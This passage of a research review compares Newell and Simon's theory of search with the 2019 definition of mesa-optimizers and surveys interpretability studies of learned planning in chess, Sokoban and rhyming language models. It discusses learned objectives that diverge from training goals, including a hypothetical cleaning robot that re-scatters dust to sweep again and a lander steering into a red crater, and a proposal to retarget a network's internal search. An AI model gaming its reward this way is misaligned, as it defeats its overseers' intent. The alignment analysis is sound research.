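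The puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT shows why the question is useful. Solving it takes about 18.5 bits of information, and the first four steps supply nearly 16 of them by applying constraints alone.

Compression is another source of bits. The chunks that help chess masters remember real positions give them no advantage with random arrangements of pieces. The masters' concepts leave out most of the arrangements that never occur in play, so good positions make up a larger share of what remains. William Chase and Simon published the best-known experiments on this effect in 1973. Some of Simon's work therefore bears on the later debate, though it comes from the psychology of memory rather than the theory of search.

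A candidate in such a search might be a constraint, a threat or the answer to a simplified subproblem. A single constraint can be useful for many goals. Almost any plan for a long-distance trip requires booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. Means-ends analysis produces subgoals of this kind, so NicholasKees and janus also return to that method, though less completely than Wentworth. They keep the search over candidates but change what the candidates are.

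NicholasKees and janus also suggest how a transformer might do this. Transformers often seem to reach a provisional answer in early layers and refine it in later ones. A network could use its provisional answer to identify a constraint, use the constraint to improve the answer, and repeat. If the answer violates the constraint, this is close to naming a difference and reducing it. They offer this as a possibility and admit that nobody knows what form a goal would take inside such a process.

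By 2026, some researchers had turned from defining search to specifying experimental tests, such as the one in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, described earlier. Such a test doesn't require a network to compare several candidates, so a network that represented only a goal and a subgoal could pass, though it would probably not count as an optimizer under the 2019 definition.

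## Assumptions the definition kept, changed and added

Newell and Simon's theory and the 2019 definition of an optimizer share several assumptions and differ on others, whether or not the theory influenced the definition. The table compares their assumptions and gives a classical exception to each.

| Assumption | Classical theory | 2019 definition | Classical exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept: search is an internal process | A program searches because of the steps it runs | A network searches because of the algorithm it runs | Trying combinations on a real lock, which does the testing |
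| Kept: the criterion is separate | The test is separate from the generator | The system explicitly represents its objective function | The equation solver, whose generator contains much of the test |
| Kept: the space is given | A problem comes with a problem space | An optimizer already has a search space | Simon's architect, who adds materials and requirements along the way |
| Changed: how to judge a candidate | Yes or no | A score, which should be high | Hill climbing, which has scores but no test for a solution |
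| Changed: the order of work | One candidate after another | Any order | Dragon, which followed every permitted path in parallel |
| Added: search gives a system a coherent goal | The goal belongs to the problem | The goal belongs to the system | The General Problem Solver, which received a new goal with each problem |

### Looking inside

In their lecture, Newell and Simon argued that programs are not black boxes, because we can "open them up and look inside". We can learn that a theorem prover's search grows out of control by running it a few times and reading the program, without building 100 copies. Hubinger and colleagues also define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, but a trained network has no readable code, so it is much harder to check which algorithm it runs.

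There was good reason to keep the assumption that behavior alone is not enough to identify search. If behavior were enough, we could credit any system with the objective "1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise". A bottle cap maximizes this objective, but we learn nothing about bottle caps from knowing this.

The word "internally" in the 2019 definition can also exclude some ordinary searches. Someone trying combinations on a real lock needs to remember only which one comes next, because the lock does the testing. Newell and Simon's definition of a problem covers this case, since it doesn't specify where the test has to happen. Under the 2019 definition, it counts as search only if the system includes the lock as well as the person. The same question of what the system includes arises when a language model writes a program, runs it and reads the error messages.

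### A criterion apart from the candidates

Hubinger and colleagues don't define "explicitly represented". Newell and Simon define a related idea, designation. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. For example, "both sides of the equation agree" designates a check that a program can run on any number. By analogy, a network would explicitly represent its objective if it contained something that let it score any candidate.

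Newell and Simon also require a symbol system to keep expressions in memory until it changes or deletes them, and to be able to hold an essentially unlimited number of them. A neural network has a fixed number of activations and recomputes them in every forward pass. The 2019 definition doesn't mention symbols, which lets it cover networks but leaves unclear what makes a representation explicit.

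A criterion can also disappear into the generator. As Newell and Simon point out, the equation solver never produces an equation with a different solution from the original, so it doesn't have to check for this. The only test left is whether the equation has the form "*X* = some number". We can remove even that by using a formula for *AX* + *B* = *CX* + *D*:

*X* = (*D* − *B*) / (*A* − *C*)

For 5*X* + 3 = 2*X* + 12, the formula gives 9/3 = 3. It solves every equation of this type that has exactly one solution, without generating or testing candidates.

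### What a given space omits

Both definitions assume that someone or something has already chosen the space to search, so they leave out a choice that can make a problem much easier. One example is the puzzle of whether dominoes can cover a checkerboard with two opposite corners missing. A search through domino placements would have to rule out a huge number of arrangements to show that they can't. Counting colors shows it in a few steps, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing corners are the same color.

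Suppose the search space is the set of tile arrangements, and each arrangement's score is the number of squares it covers. The top and bottom rows each have seven squares left, so three tiles can cover six squares in each. The other six rows take four tiles each. This arrangement covers 60 of the 62 squares, and no arrangement covers more. A perfect optimizer would return this arrangement or another with the same score.

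The question was whether 31 tiles can cover the whole board. A search through arrangements of tiles cannot find the color argument that rules this out, because that argument is not an arrangement. A program could establish that the task is impossible by trying every arrangement, but this would not explain why it is impossible.

To find the explanation, the solver has to describe the board by the number of squares of each color. In Newell and Simon's terms, the solver moves from searching possible solutions to searching possible representations.

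A network that discovered this argument would be an optimizer under the 2019 definition if it compared several descriptions of the board. If it produced the right description immediately, it would probably not count, even though it had solved the puzzle in the more intelligent way.

Programmers usually supplied the problem spaces of classical programs. In a trained network, training would have to produce the space as well as the search, so researchers can't assume they know what the candidates are.

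### From a test to a score

A score can express a yes-or-no test, as in the red-door example from Hubinger and colleagues, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Find-best problems show that a yes-or-no test cannot generally replace a score, so the 2019 definition is broader than the classical one in this respect.

The more important difference is when the search stops. Generate-and-test stops at the first candidate that passes. Simon called accepting a good enough option, rather than looking for the best one, "satisficing". Hubinger and colleagues worry that a mesa-optimizer might take extreme actions to maximize its objective. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It will scatter the dust again if it can, so that it can sweep again. A robot that only tested whether the floor was clean,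 and stopped when it was, would have no reason to do this.

The definition requires only a search for elements that "score high", so it seems to include a program that accepts the first plan scoring above 90. But when Hubinger and colleagues describe the relationship between the two objectives mathematically, they assume that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its objective. The worry about extreme actions applies much more to a system that finds the best policy than to one that stops at 90.

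Classical chess programs used scores only as a proxy for the real goal, checkmate. A mesa-objective, by contrast, is whatever criterion the system uses to choose its outputs. Taken literally, this makes the objective of Shannon's program a count of pieces and other features a few moves ahead, not winning the game. The 2019 definition gives no way to distinguish an estimate from the goal it estimates.

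### Order, memory and time

Newell and Simon reasoned that search is serial because resources are limited. The 2019 definition doesn't specify an order for the search, but Hubinger and colleagues discuss how limits on time and memory affect whether training produces a search.

On time, they offer a conjecture that they call speculative. It concerns circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. They conjecture that neither the circuit that solves a problem with the fewest operations nor the one that solves it with the fewest sequential steps can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is that a search uses operations on candidates that it rejects, while a circuit of minimal size has no unnecessary operations.

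They expect search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results and return to them. Such a network can produce an output before it finishes its computation. A language model that writes out its reasoning has this kind of memory because it can read its own earlier text.

Newell and Simon knew that a search could follow several lines at once. They described a version of the Hearsay speech system that searched in parallel at the levels of sounds, words, grammar and meaning. Each search wrote its results on a shared "blackboard", where the others could use them to rule out hypotheses. The activations that pass between a network's layers may resemble this blackboard more than a list of candidates.

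### Does search give a system a goal?

The General Problem Solver could search for a proof on one run and a way across a river on the next. Its search procedure had no lasting goal of its own, whereas a mesa-optimizer is supposed to pursue the same objective in every situation.

Hubinger explained on AXRP why search might have this effect. A model that searches looks through a large space and selects by some criterion. Its output is therefore heavily selected, which makes the criterion "an objective of sorts". For example, if a program returns the best of 1,000 random plans, its choice will typically be about a one-in-a-thousand plan by that criterion.

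This is a good argument that each output strongly reflects some criterion. But a coherent goal also requires the criterion to stay the same from one situation to the next, and the argument doesn't establish that. The General Problem Solver is a counterexample to the step from the first claim to the second, which the 2019 paper assumes without argument.

*Malign generalization without internal search* argues that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing without searching. Suppose that training always shows a lunar lander red landing pads, and it learns these rules:

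1. If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50.
2. If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50 percent and the right at 45.
3. If red ground is directly below, run both at 35 percent.

If a crater is red and the real pad is blue, the lander will guide itself skilfully into the crater. This is the same failure as in the red-door example, but the lander never considers more than one action.

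More capable agents could use the same structure, with rules that call complicated subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A reader objected that finding a route involves search. The reply was that the search may work perfectly, because the fault lies in the rules that decide when to use it.

Hubinger answered that such an agent is an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation, and that a few fixed rules of this kind would be easy to interpret. He still thought that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous would require optimization, though he was quite uncertain. The opposing example was a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It seems more natural to say that this person follows two instructions, although we could also say that they maximize one strange objective.

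Both descriptions are accurate, so it is more useful to ask how much an objective helps us predict the system's behavior. An objective with two parts is still useful. If every situation needs its own part, the "objective" becomes a list of what the system does, like the bottle cap's trivial objective. Hubinger was more concerned about systems in which the objective and the search keep changing each other, as he thought happens in humans.

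### Searching and having heuristics

Hubinger and colleagues contrast a mesa-optimizer with a network of "highly-tuned heuristics". They also describe the general strategy for playing chess as "heuristic-guided tree search". In Newell and Simon's theory, heuristics are part of search, so having them doesn't rule out searching.

A heuristic can guide search or replace it. Shannon's program could use the heuristic "capturing a queen is usually good" to decide which moves to explore, or to score the resulting positions. Another program could contain the same knowledge as a rule, "if you can capture a queen, do it", and play the move without considering anything else. So if we learn that a network contains heuristics, we still don't know whether it searches.

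Heuristics can also become part of the objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may save a mesa-optimizer work by making it value things that usually lead to a high score on the base objective. For example, humans care directly about food and pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain is itself one of a human's goals, whereas in A* such knowledge would be part of *h* and leave the goal unchanged.

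When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted a version of their paper online, one reader argued in the discussion that enough learned heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, even if adding search would improve it further. A co-author believed that AlphaZero's network without the tree search played chess at about the level of an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, but suspected that the network did some searching internally. The example therefore doesn't clearly support or undercut the reader's argument.

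Another reader proposed a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string. After each turn, a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code that changes unpredictably when the input changes. The first player wins if the first bit of the hash is 1 after ten turns. A program can play perfectly by running minimax on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, but there is no visible pattern it could use to learn a good heuristic.

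If the string always starts empty, a table could replace the search. It would need an entry for each position in which someone has to move, or 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries. With a random starting string, the table would be far too large, and the players would have to search. This game is therefore a good example of a task that requires search, but it doesn't reward intelligent search, because it has nothing that a generator could use to choose better candidates.

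### Swapping the objective

If a program represents its criterion separately, we might expect to be able to replace it, as we can in naive generate-and-test.

Wentworth based a safety proposal on this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find a network's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, and then find the network's search process and direct that process at the concept. This would eliminate mesa-objectives that differ from the intended one, although someone would still have to choose a safe target. The proposal assumes that the network has both a suitable concept and a search process that can accept a new target.

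Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the second assumption. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans or a million, but then most of the work is in deciding which plans to generate, and a new scorer doesn't change that. Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be equating search with guessing and checking, and cited A* as an alternative. Shah answered that A* has the same problem, because its heuristic has to change when its goal does.

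A small example shows why. A road has eleven positions, numbered 0 to 10, and each step costs 1. A* starts at 5 and has to reach 10, so it uses the estimate *h*(*n*) = 10 − *n*. Now suppose we move the goal to 0:

| Estimate | States developed before A* reaches 0 |
|---|---|
| The right one for the new goal, *h*(*n*) = *n* | 5 |
| None, *h*(*n*) = 0 | 9 or 10, depending on how it breaks ties |
| The old one, *h*(*n*) = 10 − *n* | 10 |

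With the old estimate, A* goes all the way to 10 before it tries the other direction. It also loses its guarantee of finding a shortest route, because the old estimate is 10 at the new goal, where the true remaining distance is 0. On a map with several routes, it could return one that is longer than necessary.

Wentworth answered that a program can generate new heuristics automatically by solving relaxed problems. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (2011) illustrates this with the sliding-tile puzzle. A tile may move only to a square that is adjacent and empty. If we ignore the requirement that the square be empty, each tile can go straight to its place, and the total number of moves is Doran and Michie's distance count. For a different final arrangement, the same procedure gives a different count, and nobody has to design a new heuristic.

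Estimates from relaxed problems also preserve A*'s guarantee of finding an optimal solution. *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates* (2018) explains that removing a constraint adds connections between states and sometimes adds states. Every solution to the original problem still works in the relaxed one, so the cost of the best relaxed solution, which is used as the estimate, never exceeds the true cost.

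Automatic heuristics still take work to compute. *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search* (2011) traces the idea back to at least 1979 and describes pattern databases. To build one, a program simplifies a problem until it can solve every state by blind search, then stores each state's distance to the goal in a table. Looking up an estimate is then very fast, but a new goal generally needs a new table because the stored distances apply only to the original goal.

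The method also requires access to the constraints. A program can drop the rule that a square must be empty only if that rule is separate from the others. A network might use the rule without representing it in a way that would let the network or anyone else remove it.

Another participant in the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave an example in which relaxation may not be enough. If Stockfish were redirected to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its heuristics for recognizing winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably require a separate learning process. A defender of the proposal accepted that a redirected system might be less efficient, but thought it could still be good enough if it was general and faced only moderate competition.

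Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they had been imagining different systems. Shah had pictured a network that is a single A* search with one permanent goal. Training would likely fill such a network with heuristics for that goal, making it hard to redirect. Wentworth had pictured a search procedure that the network uses repeatedly for different subgoals, and wanted to replace only the top-level goal. Shah found this plausible, though he still expected trained systems to be more specialized. But he asked what the mesa-objective of such a system would be. A search that accepts any goal is the easiest to redirect, but there is also the least reason to say that it has an objective of its own.

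### The toy model

The cost of adapting search to new goals and environments also matters for whether training produces it. In the toy model that Hubinger and colleagues use, training selects the amount of search, *x*, that maximizes

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

As before, *P* is the total that training supplies in bits, *f*(*x*) is the cost of building the search, and *N* is the number of environments. Training can't spend more than it has, so *f*(*x*) can't exceed *P*. If every bit of search costs *k* bits to build, then *f*(*x*) = *kx* and the formula becomes

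*P*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*) × *x*

Each additional bit of search therefore adds one bit in every environment and removes *k*/*N* bits of tuning. If *k* is less than *N*, the best choice is to spend everything on search. If *k* is greater than *N*, the best choice is no search at all. With *P* = 100:

| Cost of search | *N* | Total without search | Total with the most search possible | Best *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
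| *f*(*x*) = 2*x* | 10 | 10 | 50 (*x* = 50) | 50 |
| *f*(*x*) = 2*x* | 1 | 100 | 50 (*x* = 50) | 0 |
| *f*(*x*) = 20*x* | 10 | 10 | 5 (*x* = 5) | 0 |

The first two rows show the paper's main conclusion, that more varied environments favor search. The last row shows how much this conclusion depends on the number of bits search requires. If training has to fit the search procedure to each of ten environments, and each fitting takes 2 bits per bit of search, the total is 20*x* and the advantage disappears. Adding more environments doesn't restore it, because the total then grows as fast as *N*.

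Hubinger and colleagues assume that *f*(*x*) is roughly independent of *N* because optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. In the discussion of the posted version, a reader called this clearly false for any realistic optimizer, including humans. A good search procedure uses knowledge of its environment, which training has to supply. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way streets is easy if no route returns to its starting point, but very hard in general. A procedure built for the easy case depends on that property. A co-author agreed that *f*(*x*) would vary, but expected the amount of optimization needed to vary more between environments. The reader had the opposite intuition, and neither offered measurements.

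The number of bits needed may well be somewhere in between. Suppose each bit of search takes 2 bits for general machinery and another 0.5 to fit it to each environment. Then *f*(*x*) = (2 + 0.5*N*)*x*, and search is worth building if there are more than four environments. With ten environments, the best *x* is 100/7, or about 14, instead of 50. If the fitting takes one bit or more per environment, search is never worth building in this model.

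The model also assumes that tuning for one environment is useless in the others, but many heuristics are useful in several. Straight-line distance, for instance, works on any road map. Suppose half of the tuning helps everywhere and the rest is divided among the environments. With ten environments, each bit of tuning is then worth 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 bits in each. Even at the original cost of 2*x*, the total is

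0.55 × (100 − 2*x*) + *x* = 55 − 0.1*x*

and the best *x* is again 0.

If the number of bits needed to build search rises linearly with the amount of search, it is also best to put either all of training's bits into search or none, whereas AlphaZero combines search with learned heuristics. A mix can be best if each additional bit of search is harder to build than the last. For example, if *x* bits of search take *f*(*x*) = *x*² bits to build and there are ten environments, the best *x* is 5, and training uses 25 bits for search and 75 for tuning.

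Hubinger and colleagues note that a network's computing power limits *x*. Blind generate-and-test needs about 2ˣ candidates to supply *x* bits, so the 50 bits in the first row would take about 10¹⁵ candidates. No practical network could test that many in a forward pass. It would need heuristics to supply 50 bits with fewer candidates, and *f*(*x*) would have to include the optimization needed to learn those heuristics.

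This is Newell's trade-off between generality and power. A weak method works in many environments, so the resources it needs depend little on *N*, but it supplies few bits for a given amount of computation. A stronger method supplies more because it uses knowledge of a particular environment, which takes training to acquire. The toy model treats *f*(*x*) as independent of *N* for any *x*, and so assumes that search can be both general and powerful.

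Ten rules about configuring computers cut the number of decisions Soar needed by more than 90 percent, which gives some idea of how much the extra knowledge can help. If a network could generate such rules, as Wentworth expects general-purpose search to do, *f*(*x*) might stay nearly constant as the number of environments grew. But much of the advantage that the toy model gives to search would disappear if training had to supply the rules separately for each environment.

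## What studies of trained networks found

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues predicted that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well, and researchers can now check this. A footnote limits the claim to networks with reasonable amounts of computation, presumably because an enormous table of positions could also play well.

To test this, somebody first has to train such a network, and then somebody has to look inside it.

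### Grandmaster chess without built-in search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers on positions from 10 million human chess games. For each legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion examples. The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates, so it is an amortized version of Stockfish's search.

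A short program chooses each move by running the network once for every legal move and playing the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. "Without search" therefore means that no code looks beyond the next move. The program still fits the generate-and-evaluate template because it lists candidates and picks the one with the best score, but programmers wrote that loop. Any learned search would have to happen inside a single forward pass, while the network scores one move.

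The system reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain its skill. When the network and Stockfish both gave all of the network's top five moves a winning chance above 99 percent, Stockfish chose among them, because the network sometimes switched between several winning plans without finishing any.

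Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that imitates Stockfish's choice and gives every move a probability in one pass. Among small networks, this version solved 65.7 percent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for the one that scores moves separately. The difference came largely from the amount of training data, since each position provides about 30 scored moves but only one best move. The difference is therefore poor evidence that scoring moves separately helps.

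Built-in search still improves play a great deal. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, had a rating of 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. For a player rated *d* points higher than the opponent, the usual formula gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10⁻ᵈᐟ⁴⁰⁰)

A 566-point rating lead corresponds to scoring about 96 percent of the available game points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, but on a different scale.

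An ordinary network can therefore play chess very well, but we can't tell from its strength whether it searches. Among networks with the same number of weights, those with two or four layers solved about half of the puzzles, and those with eight or more solved about 80 percent. This is weak evidence of search, because extra layers allow more of the sequential steps a search would need, but they also allow more complicated pattern recognition.

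### Looking ahead inside Leela

Leela's network is easier to study than most because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights, without Leela's tree search. They asked whether the network looks ahead, meaning that it represents future moves of the best line and uses them to choose the current move.

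They collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each has one best line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Their main method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Change one detail of the board so that the right move is no longer best, and run the network again.
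3. Run it on the original board once more, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how much the odds of the right move fall.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by *e*⁻¹·⁸⁸ = 0.15, so a move that starts with a probability of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, falls to 0.15/1.15, or 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. That effect averaged 0.55.

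They also found that one of the network's attention heads, which copy information between squares, carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the connection between those two squares, one of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

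This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the interventions changed the network's choice as predicted. But Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles, many of which begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in those that do not. They also followed only one line of play. They suggest that comparing several lines might be called search, but they did not test whether Leela does this. Intervening on the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious. Minimax depends on finding the opponent's best reply, so the study lacks evidence for an important part of that algorithm.

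### Two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh seems to be near the network's limit, since a probe could predict it only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The results also depended heavily on the type of position. One attention head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another when it didn't.

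Cruz then took 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good lines, A and B. Patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A. Patching the landing square of B's third move often did the same, so the network's preference for B depends partly on what happens later in that line.

This shows that Leela represents more than one line, but not that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100 percent, so a patch that only lowers B's score also raises A's probability. Suppose A and B each have 48 percent and all other moves share 4 percent. If a patch lowers B's log score by 1 and changes nothing else, A's probability rises to 69 percent. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

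Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with many simpler units called features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". By removing features one at a time, they identified the 100 that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, the features shared by both moves made up 7.05 percent of the combined set, or about 13 of each move's 100. Removing a feature also affected other features for the same move much more than features for the other move.

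The network therefore appears to process the moves it rates highest in parallel and largely separately. This is partly because it is designed to calculate each move's final score only from the activations at the piece's starting and destination squares. Separate rules for separate moves would produce the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to search.

One position from Lin and colleagues is hard to reconcile with reliable search. White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, below the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. Some of the network's reasoning was sound, since the probability of the queen's capture fell to 9.3 percent when they altered a feature so that the network treated the target pawn as defended. However, removing one of White's own pawns, which was irrelevant to the checkmate, raised that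 probability to 91.7 percent. Even a search one move deep would play the checkmate with or without that pawn.

### Right answers that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such failures are common. They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would play if its calculation stopped at a given layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some earlier layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these lines ended in checkmate.

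Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found that the same squares and attention head mattered, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy. But the last layers favored safe moves, and the right move was usually a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

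Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, gives each position a value. In 97.0 percent of these puzzles, it gave a higher value to the position after the right move than to the one after the move it chose. A program that compared the two values would therefore usually have chosen correctly. Sandmann and colleagues obtained these values by running the network on each later position, so we don't know whether the network computes anything similar while it chooses a move. If it does, the comparison doesn't reliably determine its choice.

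The training objective is to match the visit counts of a tree search, as in AlphaZero. In these puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of that search's visits went to the right move, so the objective is not at fault.

The 2019 prediction is partly right. Leela's network represents future moves and passes information about them back to the current one, as a tree search does. But nobody has shown that it picks the opponent's best reply, or that it compares lines by the values of the positions they lead to. Its computation resembles a few parts of minimax, combined with strong preferences that can override them.

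### A Sokoban player that builds plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned the game by reinforcement learning, from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They are recurrent, meaning they use the same layers repeatedly and keep activations from one move to the next. A typical version runs three layers three times before each move. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to make learned search more likely.

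The earliest evidence came from behavior. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) tested for properties that a planning agent should have, such as the ability to handle unfamiliar puzzles. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) then found activations that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and affected what it did. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute, and training encouraged this behavior.

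Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter definition, under which a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the plans influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes across the board.

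To test whether the routes mattered, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the start of the long one. Doing this in the final layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random changes of similar size. When the agent had to push a box along the route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

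The evidence for evaluation is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which the agent first plans an obvious route that is blocked or too long, then changes to another. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting. This could be because the agent was evaluating and rejecting bad plans, or because it needed more time to finish forming a route.

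### How the plans grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations covering the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there, usually in a particular direction. Planning works roughly like this:

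1. The network activates a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these fragments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. If a fragment runs into a wall, a negative activation spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can develop.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

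Erasing the stored contents of the path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing those of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The researchers also built a puzzle with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the routes compete, both stayed active.

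These experiments show that the network represents competing candidate routes and chooses between them, but not that it evaluates them separately. The same activation that represents a route also determines whether it is chosen, so no part of the network scores a finished route.

The network prefers short routes without needing to calculate their lengths, unlike the comparer, the maze solver that measures each route. Suppose one route has four steps and another has six, and both grow by one step from each end in every round. The shorter route is complete after two rounds and the longer one after three, by which time the shorter one may already have suppressed it. The comparer would instead calculate scores of −4 and −6. Taufeeque and colleagues used the network's dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

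Among classical algorithms, the network's method is closest to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. The network does this in parallel across the whole board. A* with *h* set to 0 also spreads outward from the start, but it records the cost of each path, whereas the network relies on which route connects first.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer and that the activations in its path channels act as a learned value function. They acknowledge that these values differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

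The network clearly searches internally, but it is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition requires. It represents where the targets are and strengthens routes that reach them, which is close to Newell and Simon's yes-or-no test. However, its bias toward short routes is built into the way routes grow, so we couldn't reverse that bias by replacing a scorer.

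The layout of the network's channels also matters because it matches the board's, which makes it easy for routes to spread from square to square. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks, but all had this design. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, but did not analyze it in the same detail.

### Rhymes in language models

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming couplets. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme for the second line before writing that line. If so, the forward pass that produces the line's first word already contains information about its last word.

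*What's the plan?* (2026) divides rhyme planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the second line's rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line. In backward planning, it chooses words in the second line that lead up to that rhyme. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

A simpler explanation is that the model attends back to the first line only when it has to produce a rhyme. If the first line ends in "night", a probe at the line break may well predict that the second line will end in the same sound, but the probe could just be detecting "night", the word the model has just written.

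In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, and more clearly in larger models. But when they patched the activations there, only the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion weights, changed its rhyme. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line. In that Gemma model, five attention heads accounted for about 90 percent of the transfer of rhyme information to the line break.

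*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a more positive result for Qwen-3. Strengthening the features for a different rhyme changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because strengthening a feature shows that a model can follow a signal about rhyme, while patching the line break shows whether it normally depends on the signal stored there.

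But the researchers found no backward planning. They kept the words that a model had written on the way to the new rhyme, stopped strengthening the features, and let the model finish the line. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, so it had done little in those words to prepare for the new one. That figure is somewhat too high, because they used only couplets that the model had originally rhymed.

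In September 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?* applied the Anthropic study's method to open models. It found no plan at the line break, and changing the activations there had no effect on the rhyme in any of the combinations it tested. The method detects features that make a model write a particular rhyme word, so it could miss a plan in another form. Still, the evidence for planned rhymes depends heavily on the model and the method.

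A model that plans only forward stores a goal. One that also plans backward uses that goal to choose its next steps, somewhat like means-ends analysis. Neither kind of planning requires comparing two possible rhymes.

### Future states, alternatives and scores

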